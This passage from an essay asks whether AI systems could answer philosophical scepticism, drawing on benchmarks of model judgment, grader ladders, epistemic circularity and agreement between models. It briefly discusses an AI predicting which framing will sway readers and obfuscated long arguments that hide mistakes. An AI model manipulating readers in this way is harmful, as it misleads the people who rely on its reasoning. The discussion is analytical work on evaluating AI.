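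He also describes a problem of manipulation. An AI may be able to predict that people will give one answer if it asks a question one way, and a different answer if it asks it another way. A superintelligence explaining scepticism to us might likewise be able to predict that one essay would turn most readers into contextualists and another would turn them into followers of Moore. If so, readers' being convinced by an essay would be very weak evidence that it was right.

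### How good AI systems are now

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, try to work around the lack of known correct answers. They think people can often judge an argument even when they cannot judge its conclusion. For example, someone may have no idea whether utilitarianism is true and still see that an objection to it misses the point.

They collected 951 critiques of short philosophical and political arguments, about half of them written by language models, and rated each from 0 to 1. One argument in the set claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises:

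1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought, morally, to marry Madeline.
2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie ought, morally, to marry her.

One critique is that premise 1 already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this critique 0, 0 and 0.05, because premise 1 is only about what somebody believes. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. A better critique, which the raters scored at 0.95 or above, is that the moral claim comes in with premise 2, according to which people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia believes they ought to do.

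This was one of the model's worst mistakes. To measure overall performance, Cooper and colleagues took pairs of critiques of the same argument and checked whether a model ranked them in the same order as their main rater, Emery Cooper. A wrong order counted more when her two ratings were further apart.

| Judge | Average error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 |
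| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.158 |
| Random guessing | 0.173 |

Random guessing gets about half the pairs wrong, so GPT-5's error corresponds to getting a little under a quarter wrong, if all pairs count equally. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, and developers have released much stronger models since.

Letting a model "think" before it answered made little difference. It reduced Claude Opus 4.1's error from 0.090 to 0.086 and increased Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112. Cooper and colleagues guess that developers train this thinking mainly on mathematics and programming, where they can check the answers, and that the skill does not carry over to philosophy. If so, this is some evidence that AI will be relatively weak at philosophy.

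A model could score quite well just by recognising a critique's style, because the critiques that models wrote were mostly weak and the long ones that the researchers wrote were almost always strong. The test also cannot show that a model is better than its graders, because a system that understood an argument better than Emery Cooper did would lose marks whenever it disagreed with her.

Legal philosophy offers a narrower test. Judges with different views about the sources of law can reach different verdicts from the same statutes. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark with two tasks, one on how well models understand such views and one on how well they apply them to legal reasoning. A model could excel at both without being able to tell which view of the law is right.

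Other researchers have looked at whether readers can tell AI writing from human writing. *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of research with language models, describes GPT-3's imitations of the philosopher Daniel Dennett in earlier work as convincing, particularly to non-specialist readers. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), participants read justifications for moral and non-moral choices and guessed whether a human or a language model had written each one. They did better than chance but were right less than 75 per cent of the time.

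In one anecdote, the philosopher Jason Bridges asked ChatGPT for a thousand-word essay criticising T. M. Scanlon's moral theory. The philosophy blog Leiter Reports called the result "alarmingly competent" in *How much trouble are we in with the ChatGPT5?* (2025). But Bridges had told ChatGPT what to argue, which is often the hardest part. The podcast host Rob Wiblin lists "how absurdly useful ChatGPT is for analytic philosophy" among the topics of his interview with the philosopher William MacAskill.

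An essay can be competent and pass for human work without being right, since professional philosophers publish competent essays on both sides of most questions. The first *AI Philosophy Competition* should be a harder test of quality. It accepts essays written mainly by AI until 31 October 2026, and the judges, who include David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves, will announce the results at the end of January. But the judges will presumably reward good arguments, because they have no list of true conclusions to check the essays against.

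### The case for optimism

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought. The author thinks there is about a 60 per cent chance that people could in principle build an AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions. The estimate does not cover the rest of philosophy or the timing. The author expects that an AI that did not find the right answers would probably still get closer to them than people do.

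Part of the case is that philosophers need few experiments, so an AI would not have to wait for laboratory results. The author grants that this shows only that progress could be fast if AI were good at philosophy. A world with superintelligence would also have plenty of intelligence to use in inventing better methods than anyone has thought of so far.

The more substantial argument starts from things people already know but cannot verify. The author claims to know, for example, that the universe did not begin five minutes ago, and that a leprechaun did not just appear in the bedroom and then vanish. People's philosophical ability is a side effect of evolving to be clever enough to survive and reproduce. If people acquired some philosophical knowledge by accident, an AI whose developers are trying to make it think clearly should acquire more.

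The sceptic will not accept this argument, because one of the author's examples of philosophical knowledge is that the external world is real, and the sceptic denies that anybody knows this. The argument has some force for other people, but they disagree about which philosophical claims they know. The author claims to know the answer to a well-known probability puzzle, but admits that readers may want to choose another example.

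It is also possible that philosophical ability comes with general intelligence, so that anyone who builds a superintelligence gets a great philosopher. The author is unsure, because careful reasoning may only make a thinker's beliefs more consistent, and a consistent thinker who started with mistaken beliefs could remain wrong.

### A ladder of judges

Good philosophy is easier to recognise than to produce, and one of the essay's proposals relies on this. Many people can see that Derek Parfit was a brilliant philosopher, but very few could have written his books. Human philosophers could therefore grade AI systems and train them until the best were somewhat better than the graders. Those systems would then grade the next generation, and so on.

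The graders would mark the quality of the reasoning, whether or not they agreed with the conclusion. Developers could also build several ladders and trust the results on which the ladders converged.

The author sees two ways this could fail. The graders may eventually be unable to recognise work better than their own. Or the best possible follower of Kant may be exactly as good a philosopher as the best possible utilitarian, so that different series of graders end at different moral theories. The author doubts the second possibility, because enough skill in biology lets people see that the theory of evolution is true, and enough skill in philosophy might let them see that a moral theory is true.

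The worry that good reasoning can lead to different conclusions seems serious given the history of scepticism. Barry Stroud and Michael Williams disagreed about whether the sceptic's question depends on a theory that people can do without. A grader who ignored their conclusions would give both high marks and have no basis for favouring either.

Errors could also build up over generations. If each generation had a 95 per cent chance of judging the next one well, the chance that twenty in a row would do so is only about 36 per cent. People could at least test the first steps now, for example by having undergraduates rank professors' papers and comparing their rankings with those of other professors.

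### Trusting whatever works elsewhere

The essay's author thinks a plan from the researcher Carl Shulman is arguably the most promising. It goes like this:

1. Train several superintelligent systems, each with a different "epistemic constitution", meaning a general approach to forming beliefs. One might give more weight to intuitions about particular cases, and another might care more about simple theories.
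2. Test them on questions that people can check, in mathematics, physical science and forecasting.
3. Put the unverifiable questions to the systems that did best, and trust their answers.

To guard against the quirks of a single winner, one could combine the views of several.

The author names two weaknesses in this plan. The best way to reason about checkable questions may not be the best way to reason about others. Some questions, perhaps including moral ones, may also require starting with the right intuitions, which good habits of reasoning cannot supply. But if this plan failed, the author finds it hard to see what else could assure us that a system's answers were right.

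Neither problem is specific to scepticism, but the plan would have trouble with scepticism too. Two systems might reach the final, one confident that we live in the ordinary world and the other equally confident that we live in a vat that copies it perfectly. No test of their predictions could distinguish them, so the plan could not choose between them.

A defender could reply that real constitutions would be more general than this. A preference for simple theories might lead a system both to forecast better and to reject the brain-in-a-vat hypothesis. But success at prediction would not justify using that preference to choose between hypotheses that make the same predictions, as Solomonoff's method shows.

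The plan might work better for the entailment principle, which is a claim about knowledge and not about where we are. Mathematicians and philosophers both refute general claims by finding counterexamples, so a system that was excellent at this in mathematics could be good at it in philosophy too. The results of Cooper and colleagues suggest that developers should not assume the skill will carry over.

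### A good record is not an answer to the sceptic

To know that a system has predicted a thousand storms correctly, somebody has to have seen the forecasts and the weather. Its record therefore consists of facts about the external world, which the sceptic says nobody knows.

In 1986 the philosopher William Alston called this kind of problem epistemic circularity. Suppose I argue that my eyes are reliable because on Monday I seemed to see a cup and there was a cup, on Tuesday I seemed to see a dog and there was a dog, and so on. I found out about the cup and the dog by looking, so I relied on my eyes to establish the premises. This differs from ordinary circularity, in which the conclusion is one of the premises. Alston thought that such an argument could still justify its conclusion if my eyes really were reliable. But we can't use it to tell reliable sources from unreliable ones, because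 a fortune teller could use a crystal ball to confirm everything she had seen in it.

The driver who checked her fuel gauge only against its own readings and concluded that it was accurate comes from a 2000 paper by Jonathan Vogel, who also argued that the ordinary world is the best explanation of experience. He used the example to object to reliabilism. Philosophers call the driver's reasoning bootstrapping. In 2002 Stewart Cohen argued that the problem extends to any theory on which a source can give people knowledge before they know that it is reliable. Such theories seem to make it too easy for people to find out that the source is reliable.

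Alston, Vogel and Cohen were not writing about AI, but a similar problem arises for somebody who hopes that an AI's record will refute the sceptic:

1. The system has answered 10,000 checkable questions correctly.
2. So the system is reliable.
3. According to the system, there is an external world.
4. So there is an external world.

Anyone who accepts the first step already believes in the system, its designers and the events it predicted. The conclusion adds nothing.

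The sceptic could try to avoid this by using only questions whose answers she can check in her head. Suppose messages appear in her experience, and she has confirmed a hundred mathematical claims in them by her own reasoning. The next message says that she is not in a vat. She can build this record without assuming an external world, but it does not help her, because a brain in a vat could have received the same hundred claims and the same final message, and that message would be false.

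The circularity affects only people who want to use a system's track record to prove that there is an external world. Philosophers who only want to know where the sceptic's argument goes wrong can rely on that record as a patient relies on a doctor's. But success at forecasting or mathematics may not be a good guide to success in philosophy, and Shulman's plan has the same problem.

### Taking an AI's word for it

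Even without a record, testimony from an AI presupposes part of what the sceptic doubts. If she believes that a machine has told her something, she already believes in something outside her own mind. If a machine really did tell her that the external world exists, its claim would be true, but she could have inferred this from the fact that it told her anything at all.

Suppose a message contained the factors of an enormous number, and she multiplied them together and got that number. She could not have found the factors by her own conscious reasoning, so she would have good reason to think that something else had found them. This is an argument against the view that nothing exists except her own conscious thoughts. But she still would not know what had found the factors, which might have been a vat's computer or an unconscious part of her own mind.

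### When several systems agree

The Forethought essay recommends combining different methods and trusting them where they converge. Their agreement is stronger evidence the more independent they are. Suppose ten systems each have a 60 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and we initially think both answers are equally likely. If the systems reasoned independently and all gave the same answer, the odds that they were right would be 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1. If they had all copied the answer from the same book, the odds would be only 1.5 to 1.

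Today's language models are far from independent, since they learned from much of the same human writing. David Freeborn, a philosopher at Northeastern University's London campus, gave various models the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers' views. He found that the models "often agree with each other, even when the philosophers tend to disagree", according to Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?*. He had expected bigger differences between models marketed very differently, such as Claude and Grok. Unlike the philosophers, the models also favoured vegetarianism or veganism over eating meat.

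The models' agreement probably comes from similar training, which makes it less exciting than if they had reached it by reasoning separately. Freeborn attributes their answers partly to training data and to the instructions that companies give their models. He warns against calling the answers beliefs, because a model may be playing a role and may change its answer under pressure. The same problem is easy to see in *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey*, an informal experiment from January 2025 that asked five models how they would answer "if you had opinions".

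Models also exaggerate how much philosophers agree. *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers* (Shi and Haupt, 2026) compared seven models' imitations of philosophers with the views of 277 real ones. The models overstated how strongly different views were correlated and produced an artificial consensus, partly because they treated specialists in the same field as if they held very similar opinions.

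*Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) reports a better match. Its simulated population gave answers very similar to those of real physicists and philosophers of science, although the prompts for the physicists included little more than their field and career stage. The two results may be compatible, because a model could correctly estimate how many people hold each view but be wrong about which views the same people tend to hold. But if a model reproduces human opinion accurately, and so leans towards non-sceptical realism because four in five philosophers do, its answer should not count as new evidence that they are right.

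Developers could make the agreement more informative, for example by removing all discussion of scepticism from one system's training text and checking whether it finds the same mistake in the argument as a system trained on the full text. Agreement between systems with different epistemic constitutions would also be stronger evidence than agreement between several versions of the same design. But no number of systems could satisfy the external-world sceptic, because if she is in a vat, all their answers reach her through the vat's computer.

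### Following the argument oneself

A student who understands infinite series can see for herself why Achilles catches the tortoise, without trusting Cauchy or Weierstrass. It would make no difference if she had found the explanation in an anonymous letter or a dream. Similarly, the reader of a short, clear diagnosis of the sceptic's mistake could judge its premises and reasoning without assuming that the AI that produced it was reliable, or even existed. Even a brain in a vat would be right to accept the diagnosis, as long as it was only about what knowledge or evidence requires.

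This works less well for a forty-page argument. By page thirty, the reader is relying on her memory of page three, or on that page not having changed since she read it. She may also miss a bad step. Cooper and colleagues mention obfuscated arguments, long arguments in which a mistake is hidden so well that nobody can find it, and think the problem is at least as serious in philosophy as elsewhere. This is partly why they asked their raters to score clarity.

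As a precaution, a reader could ask the system for its best argument that the entailment principle is true. If she found it as convincing as the original argument, she would learn that her sense of conviction was a poor guide. A second system could look for the weakest premise in each argument, although its criticisms might also be misleading.

Clay and Ontiveros, in *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, describe programs that would help with this by finding relevant literature, putting arguments into logical form, showing which sets of claims are consistent, or answering as a particular philosopher might have. They have in mind tools for philosophers, not a superintelligence that does philosophy for people. They think such tools could matter to philosophy as much as the invention of writing did. A reader of the forty pages could use them to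 find the two or three premises on which the solution depends, and to see what else she would have to give up if she accepted those premises.

Part of this is already possible. In *The purpose of philosophical AI will be* (2024), Noichl doubted that language models like those of the time would write interesting philosophy on their own, but showed that they could map it. He used them to extract 6,059 positions from 1,025 papers on the philosophy of AI and to record whether each paper argued for or against them. The models also had odd weaknesses, such as being unable to tell him reliably that no European country begins with Q. A newer model pointed this out when he asked it to check the finished essay for typing errors.

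A similar map of the literature on scepticism would show whether the system's argument was new or had already met an objection, but not whether the objection was any good.

The source of an argument still matters in deciding whether to read it. *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (Daily Nous, 2026) points out that a good argument is good whoever wrote it, but readers have limited time and often cannot check every detail. Human authorship is some evidence that a piece of philosophy deserves attention, because at present human experts think better than language models. If a future system had a long record of finding mistakes that philosophers later recognised, that record would be a good reason to spend a month on its forty pages.

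If, after a month, she understood the argument and accepted its premises, she would have her own reason to reject the entailment principle. If no human could understand the argument, as McGinn might expect, she would have only the system's testimony against the principle. That could be enough for somebody who trusts the system and just wants to know whether the principle is false, but the sceptic doubts that the system exists.
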